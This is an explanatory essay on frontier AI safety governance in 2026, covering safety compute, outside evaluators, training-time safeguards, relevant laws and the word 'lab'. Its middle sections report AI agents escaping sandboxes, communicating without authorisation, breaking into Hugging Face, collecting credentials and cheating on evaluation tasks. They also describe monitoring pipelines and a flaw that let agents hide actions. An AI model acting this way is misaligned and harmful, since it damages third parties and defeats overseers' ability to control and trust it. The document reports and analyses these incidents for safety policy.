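In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July. Safety's share was 12 per cent of the computing allotted to AI-driven research, in which models do much of the work. The Indian Express reported both figures. If the AI-driven research is part of the larger total, safety's share of the remaining computing must have been below 6 per cent.

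Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate for Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026 works out at about $230 million a week. If safety's 6 per cent share was typical, it got roughly $14 million a week, which few universities could spend on AI research in a year. That is about 4 per cent of the company's whole computing bill, which includes the computing used to serve customers.

One week is a small sample, and a single large training run could change the percentages. Outsiders also don't know how Anthropic classified the work. A project to stop Claude from giving dangerous instructions might count as safety even though customers would also want it, and the merged methods described above make such cases common. Regular figures would still be very useful, because investors and regulators could ask why if the share fell from 6 to 3 per cent during a race to release a model.

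Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express, which relied on Reuters' review of the document. The company did not disclose how much it spends on safety and said that the returns on that spending were unclear. It also said that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive.

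The prospectus's statement about competition for resources contradicts the idea that merging safety work with product work removes the conflict. If all safety research also improved the product, as training on human feedback did, it would not need to compete with model development. The statement doesn't prove that safety was losing, though, because lawyers list even unlikely problems in a prospectus.

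The staff moves announced in November are a clear gain in resources. The additional 100 people are about 2 per cent of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to thezvi, a blogger who went through its share prospectus. But managers can move them back. The drug rule gives stronger protection, because a manufacturer that closed its quality unit's laboratory to save money would be breaking the law.

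### Who can stop a release

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, oversees much of its safety work, which gives safety staff a more powerful ally than they would have at most companies. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't simply replace them with people who would release models faster. The company has told investors that its leaders may make decisions that conflict with the investors' financial interests.

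The same arrangement leaves nobody very independent of the product. The founders decide what to build, own much of the company, and judge whether it is safe to continue. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that elects a majority of the directors. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. To him, it looks more like a good general governance body than one designed for AI safety, and he thinks it will matter more once enough of the founders have left.

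A written rule can protect a safety team from having to win every argument. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to halt a model's development if tests showed that the model had crossed certain risk thresholds without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company withdrew that commitment for cases in which a competitor already had a similar model, as City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would leave it behind its rivals without making anyone safer. That may be correct, but a rule that applies only when a company is well ahead is not much help to its safety staff in a close race, when they are most likely to need it.

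Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the same month. He wrote in a farewell message that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). He gave no example in the quoted passage and said he had noticed the same thing in himself and in wider society, so it is hard to tell whether he was objecting to a particular decision.

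In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record by pointing to decisions that required sacrifices, including delaying the Mythos model and supporting safety legislation. Thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced some of them, in ways the public couldn't see. Outsiders usually can't settle this kind of disagreement because the company rarely publishes what its safety staff recommended before a decision.

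A clearer case came on 28 September 2026, when news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

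This is good evidence that staff at a merged company can stop a product, or at least persuade the people who can. The model was close to release, and its fault would not have made it useless to customers, since a model that sometimes exceeds its instructions can still write excellent code.

Two circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it was giving up an improvement rather than its whole income. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and another public failure like that would have badly damaged the company. The commercial and safety reasons for the decision therefore at least partly overlapped. A decision to shelve a model would be more informative if the model had embarrassed nobody and a rival was taking the company's customers.

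It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up in the end. By late October, thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra as the next serious competitor to Anthropic's models. The objection served its purpose if OpenAI used the delay to correct the fault, but not if the company mainly changed the version number and waited for the attention to pass. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the test results for both versions, which only OpenAI employees have.

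Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models in November, Scripps News reports, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays". The company announced the pause eleven days after its shares began trading, which counts against the prediction that going public would immediately make such decisions impossible. But the decision was still Amodei's, and he could reverse it without asking anyone outside the company.

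### Evaluators with company laptops

A company could gain some of the independence its safety team lacks by letting outsiders judge its safety. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks.

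Anthropic began a month later with six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The six may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

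Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. This sensible rule would disqualify most of Anthropic's own safety staff. Evaluators also need enough access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions, according to the paper. Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have that freedom yet, as the following table shows.

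| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require some redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | As at the second level | METR |

*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, described the terms. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it might give the group more freedom afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

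Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Two METR reports from 5 November show how such terms can work in practice, although McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's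 mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published this criticism two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not have done that, so it is fairly strong evidence of METR's independent judgement.

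Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it, but no other expert outside the company can see it.

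McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an explanation of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

The safety reason for secrecy is serious, and it supports the same choice as the commercial reason. Merged training makes this problem worse. A drug inspector can usually report that a factory was dirty without revealing the formula, but at a frontier developer, the evidence about how fast a risk is growing may be a description of how to train the next model. The company then has an interest in keeping secret the facts that an evaluator most needs to publish.

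METR relies less on money from the companies it evaluates than an ordinary auditor does. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Without that access, an evaluator would have little to evaluate. Reuters noted that experts are also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. This means a company could replace a critical evaluator the next year instead of censoring it.

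The evaluation team's size is another limitation. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. METR has about one person for every 880 Anthropic employees, and its evaluators have to read internal reports while designing their own tests. Krell would treat the arrangement as a pilot until there are more evaluators. That seems fair, though a small team can do a lot if it chooses what to look at and employees tell it where the problems are. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, which would help it find those problems.

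The comparison with banks also leaves out that bank examiners get their authority from the government regulator they work for. The regulator can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't ask the examiners to leave. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic, or anyone the warning persuades, decides what to do about it.

Even very good evaluators may check only whether a company keeps its commitments, not whether those commitments are enough. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careful operation will solve most problems with today's systems, but that Anthropic's standards are still far too low for much more capable ones. If he is right, a disaster could happen even though an evaluator had truthfully reported that Anthropic followed every procedure. METR's judgement about the early-warning threshold is encouraging because it went beyond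 whether the company had followed its procedures.

### Audits that a company can't cancel

So far most of these arrangements have depended on the developers' consent. In September Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Illinois has gone further and requires audits by law. A company with a legal duty can't drop the audit because money is short or the last one went badly, though the duty doesn't ensure that the auditors are competent.

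In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for national legislation that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. As Mathur describes the proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing, and regulators could block a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Licensing would partly solve the problem of companies choosing friendly reviewers, since a company could at most choose from a list someone else had drawn up.

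Financial conflicts of interest would still need attention. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. AI evaluation could quickly develop the same problem. Accenture, whose subsidiary is evaluating Anthropic's models, also has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on that income, but the partners responsible for it may not welcome a harsh report.

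An auditor with no ties to a developer would still have to learn how a frontier model is trained, and most of the people who can teach that work at frontier developers. Banks and their regulators have the same difficulty, and they deal with it partly by training examiners and moving them between banks. Six people at one company is a small start toward doing the same for AI. If the next team of evaluators consists of former training staff, they will know where to look, but their independence will depend partly on whether they have sold their shares in the company.

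## Safety checks during training, before there is a product to release

Safety teams and outside auditors mostly work towards one decision, whether to release a model. The usual procedure is a release check, in which a company builds a model, tests it, and then approves it for sale or holds it back. Drug and car makers do much the same, and this suits them because a tablet in a warehouse or a car on a test track can hurt very few people. Relying on this check means assuming that research is contained and that harm begins with the product.

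According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's first policy, from 2023, was unusually specific. The company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Seven tests would cover a run as it grew from 1 unit of compute to 64, but half of the compute would be used between the last two tests, when the model was nearly at its most capable.

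By April 2025, the main safety check came at release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reached the "Critical" level, the framework also required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI first concluded that a model, Astra, might be Critical on 7 August 2026. By then, agents running a different model had broken into another company.

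### How a model can do harm before release

For most of pre-training, a network only predicts text. Someone could steal its weights, but the network can't do anything outside the computation. Reinforcement learning for agents is riskier because the model writes and runs programs, installs software and opens files.

Developers run these attempts in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. A sandbox has to hold every time. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out on each attempt, and a run includes three million attempts. The chance of at least one escape is

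$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.95.$$

These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. If escaping helps an agent finish its task, training reinforces it, so later versions of the model are more likely to try again.

Testing can also be dangerous. Evaluators often remove the safeguards that a customer's version would have so they can find out the most a model can do. The company then runs the model in its least restrained form before anyone has decided whether it is safe.

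Internal deployment creates another risk. Staff want to use the best model as soon as it works, and an agent that helps with the company's code needs access to that code. A faulty agent could damage the company's monitoring or the training of its next model without reaching a customer.

### What happened in July and September 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July intrusion to reinforcement learning that the company started in May and June on several research models it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, the company had given the agents no internet access and no way to contact each other, but some agents found ways to get both. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a resulting security problem in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Staff repaired the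 affected system and restarted the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

Agents running one of the research models then escaped again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced it the next day. The agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

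A release check could not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage. The company later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation more than 100-fold. The research setting was probably more dangerous in this case than a product would have been.

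Checks during training might have helped, because agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent each other unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to the model. The evaluation also gave them a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of those may have had no solution. Yet the unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the intrusion.

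OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitors after studying the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them.

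Anthropic had similar trouble with evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. The Indian Express (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the incidents involved four models and the exercises lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. An early model collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had coordinated or deliberately evaded oversight.

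Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. That is a weakness in the release check even for judging products. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a task with no legitimate solution in a deliberately misconfigured environment.

The September incident was smaller, but it happened in a training run. One of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and question a public chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and paused its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. The incident did no known damage, but it is worrying because OpenAI had spent much of the summer trying to cut this kind of training off from the internet.

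### How the companies slowed down

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. To avoid an accident, OpenAI was now using the kind of small trials that frontier developers already ran to avoid wasting money on a large run.

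OpenAI also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine its actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour after detection. A pause at that point would have been soon enough in July if the monitors had worked as well as OpenAI estimates.

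Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pauses, though some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features.

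Anthropic's prospectus describes another delay, in which the company put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch, mentions a six-week delay to pre-training, which Anthropic said it had decided on independently of any security incidents. This may be the same delay. A company has commercial reasons to protect its weights, but a stolen model can also do harm without going through a release check.

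In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents found, then restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

Both companies decided for themselves when to pause and when it was safe to resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than pause for a fixed period. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing ensures they will. The September pause lasted 11 days, less time than the K2 Team had spent on post-training alone.

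### A safety case for an unfinished model

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal check, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

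Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applied them to the decision to develop a system, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's proposal would require a safety case partway through training, when the developer can still change the model easily.

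Such an argument might claim that the agents are unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that they couldn't get far if they did, and that staff would stop them in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI guidelines that roughly follow this pattern. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating and track how often models recognise a test. They should also use checkpoints from the run to attack their own sandboxes, after analysing whether that is safe. Records of what agents did should be stored so that nobody can alter them, and a serious alert should pause the run automatically.

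One guideline is that automated graders should not see the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If training rewarded or punished that reasoning, a model could learn to write innocent-looking thoughts while still cheating, and staff would lose one of their best ways to detect the cheating.

Deciding what the safety case should cover is hard. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. In July, a boundary around the model and its sandbox would have left out the shared services that agents used to escape. A boundary around everything on the internet would make the developer responsible for risks it can't control. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these methods to very capable AI.

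The model also changes during the period the safety argument is supposed to cover. Training is meant to produce new abilities, whereas an aircraft doesn't gain any between inspections, so test results from one checkpoint are weaker evidence about each later one. A developer would have to decide in advance how far a run could continue without new evidence.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that they would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

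### Developments since October

OpenAI's repairs have had some outside scrutiny. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number suggests that the July intrusion was part of a wider problem, though it doesn't show how serious the activity was.

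OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. Training had blurred the boundary between research and product. Kelly had divided the work at Bell Labs by what people were trying to do, whereas OpenAI's stages depend on whom and what the model can reach. These divisions can work even when the same people do the work at every stage, provided that someone enforces the reviews.

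In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which follows directly from the loss $L$:

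$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

Perplexity is a practical basis for a rule about training because a developer can forecast the loss, and therefore the perplexity, before a large run begins. Chinchilla's forecast loss of 1.94, for example, corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. If a run was likely to cross a threshold, the developer could prepare the safeguards before starting it.

Perplexity is much less useful for finding dangerous behaviour. Like the loss, it can hide rare behaviour, and the cheating that led to the July intrusion grew during reinforcement learning. InfoCom reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published values come from predictions of its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the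 limits.

### Whether the law covers a model that nobody releases

A frontier developer can drop a voluntary pause or safety case when it becomes inconvenient, so it matters what the law requires. Three laws seem most likely to cover a training run in which a company trains a dangerous research model, lets its agents act through tools, and never releases the model.

The drafters of the European Union's AI Act (2024) mainly regulated AI that reaches a market or goes into service. Three provisions protect research:

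- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model, the category that includes frontier models. The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

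A frontier developer might struggle to use the exemption in Article 2(6), because its research models rarely serve research alone. It has little need to, since Article 2(8) also exempts commercial development. Article 2(8) does not exempt real-world testing, but an escape would probably not count as such testing. The Act defines it as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and no one intended OpenAI's agents to test themselves on Hugging Face.

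For models that companies do sell, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain that it considers the life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include the provider's later development of the same model. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that is presumed to include any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks, including those that come from development. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act.

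The AI Act probably does not cover a hazardous training run if the model is never released, but it may cover an identical run if the company later sells the model in Europe. Whether the company had a duty to prevent the danger would then depend on a commercial decision made after the danger had passed.

Some cases are harder to classify because companies use the same models for both research and products. If a research model starts from the same pre-trained weights as a released one, the Commission might treat both as part of one life cycle. The Act's introductory text also says that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to build or run its commercial one might not qualify for this exemption.

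California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

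SB 53 can cover a never-released model once staff use it. It is less clear whether a training run counts as internal use, since a company could argue that it is still making the model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

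Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California, usually within 15 days. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which is known to have followed the July intrusion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether breaking out of a sandbox counts as deception. Even a reportable incident would not give California the power to approve or stop the next training run.

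New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, but made exceptions for training and evaluation. The July intrusion happened during an evaluation and the September incident during training, so the ban might have covered neither. The amended Act largely follows California's law, including its size threshold and its provisions on internal use, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

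| Law | Hazardous training run of a never-released model | Use of that model by the company's staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside the Act, unless the run belongs to the life cycle of a model on the EU market | Outside if purely internal and inessential to a product or service, with no effect on people's rights |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear, because a run may not count as internal use | Inside, for models above the size threshold; the fullest duties apply only to large developers |
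| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Unclear, for the same reason | Inside, on much the same terms as in California |

Other laws still apply, including those against breaking into computers. But these generally require that somebody meant to gain access, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, which might encourage other developers to be careful. A lawsuit comes after the damage, though, and nobody has a reason to sue over a training run that only nearly causes a disaster.

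### The burden on ordinary research

The main objection to rules on training is that they would burden researchers whose models are harmless. An hour of safety paperwork for each of the 7,000 tiny models behind *LinMix* would have taken one person nearly four years. A large company can hire people to do this paperwork, but a university group may run fewer experiments instead.

Computing thresholds remove most of this burden. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took about

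$$6\times(2.3\times10^{10})\times(1.51\times10^{13})\approx2\times10^{24}$$

operations. That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's. If a project of that size is exempt, nearly all academic training runs are too. For developers between ordinary research and the frontier, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a template that starts with cheap preliminary evaluations.

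Biology has similar rules. US laboratories must register before they possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, even if they have no plans to make a product, though small amounts of some toxins are exempt. The rules take up scientists' time, but they don't apply to most biology research.

However, the size of a training run is an imperfect guide to its danger. A short reinforcement-learning run may use little computing but start from an enormous model. California deals with this by counting all the computing that has gone into the model, but that approach also covers harmless work, such as an afternoon of fine-tuning the same model to study how it represents grammar.

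An exemption for small runs would work better if it also depended on what the model can access. Someone studying saved weights on an isolated computer mainly needs to prevent theft, while someone letting thousands of agents run code on a company network needs tested sandboxes and monitoring, even for a short run. OpenAI's August rules come close to this, since they depend on a model's capability and whether it uses tools.

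For the runs that remain, the burden is noticeable but probably bearable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers. If that inference were half of a run's computing, the whole run would need 10 per cent more computing. Delay may be a greater burden, and OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". That is a reason to apply the same rules to every frontier developer, since a careful company would then fall less far behind a careless one.

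Cursor can produce a new checkpoint of Composer every five hours, which is too often for anyone to write a proper safety case for each one. A developer that updates its model this often could instead write one safety case for the whole training loop, with limits on the tools, rewards and data, and write a new case when it wanted to exceed those limits. The model's behaviour could still change slowly and unnoticed within the limits, so the developer would have to keep testing the checkpoints.

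The hardest decision about exemptions is whether to grant one for safety research, because researchers may have to let capable agents try to escape to learn how they do it. Delaying that work could leave everyone less safe. But the July intrusion began in an evaluation that OpenAI was running partly to decide which safeguards its models needed. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, which seems better than exempting it from the rules.

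## Whether "lab" is still the right word

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that AI agents built by "leading labs" have repeatedly broken out of test environments since July 2026. The article is mainly about one of those labs, Anthropic, preparing to sell as much as $100 billion in shares. Most people don't expect a laboratory to do that, and some writers think everyone should stop using "lab" for companies that train frontier models.

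### A word for departments

In 1900 General Electric opened a research laboratory in Schenectady, New York, where scientists worked on better light bulbs. Other parts of the company made and sold the bulbs. Other manufacturers set up similar laboratories, normally as departments of the firm. Bell Labs was legally a separate corporation, but AT&T and Western Electric owned it and did the selling.

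The word "lab" has never been limited to places that do only pure science, since only a small minority of Bell Labs staff did research. It has also applied to companies that sell products. An American drug maker took the name Abbott Laboratories in 1915, and the usual French term for a drug company is *laboratoire pharmaceutique*.

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, as a nonprofit. In their early years both mostly did research that had no obvious buyer, such as training networks to play video games. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which made it a laboratory inside a larger firm, much like General Electric's. OpenAI had no parent company to sell what it discovered, and in 2020 the lab itself began selling access to its GPT-3 model.

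Anthropic changed faster. In April 2022 it had around 40 people and had just raised $580 million, which it planned to spend on infrastructure for studying increasingly powerful models, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). It released Claude in March 2023. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in a record share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). O'Brien's *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026) describes its rise from "a little-known research laboratory" to one of the leading AI companies, using "laboratory" for what Anthropic used to be.

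### The argument on the forum

The best-known case against the word is *Stop calling them labs* (sawyer, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. It argues that "labs" makes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sound like harmless groups extending human knowledge, when they are corporations seeking profit. Laboratories don't release software to hundreds of millions of users, hire many lobbyists, or compete for tens of billions of dollars of investment. Facebook and Apple also employ many researchers but aren't called labs. The post recommends "AI companies" instead.

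Sales and lobbying are a good reason not to call the whole company a lab. AT&T also sold a service to millions of people and tried to influence its regulators, but this caused no confusion about Bell Labs because the parent company had a different name. OpenAI uses one name for its researchers, its sales staff and its lobbyists.

Arden Koehler replied that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had stopped using the word "lab" about a year earlier. Another commenter, tlevin, pointed out that people outside the field don't know what an "AI lab" is and might think it isn't a company.

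Matthew Barnett defended "lab" because it separates companies that train large models from those that build products on top of them. JP Addison added that hype gives all sorts of businesses, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, a reason to call themselves AI companies. In response, sawyer said that "AI bananas" would separate the two groups equally well, and that "frontier AI company" would do it without misleading anyone. Barnett replied that scientific experiments are a major part of what these companies do, so "lab" is less arbitrary than "bananas".

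Barnett is right about the experiments, since a frontier developer may train thousands of small models to settle one question. That makes "lab" a reasonable description of part of the work. But car makers run a lot of experiments too, and people still call them car makers. "Frontier AI company" is longer, but it also distinguishes these firms from Palantir.

The original post attributed the name to "some combination of marketing and historical accident". A commenter called calebp objected that DeepMind and OpenAI deserved the name because they spent their first few years on research with few commercial uses in sight, whereas Facebook and Apple were businesses almost from the start. The poster and calebp agreed about the history, and that the companies had since changed.

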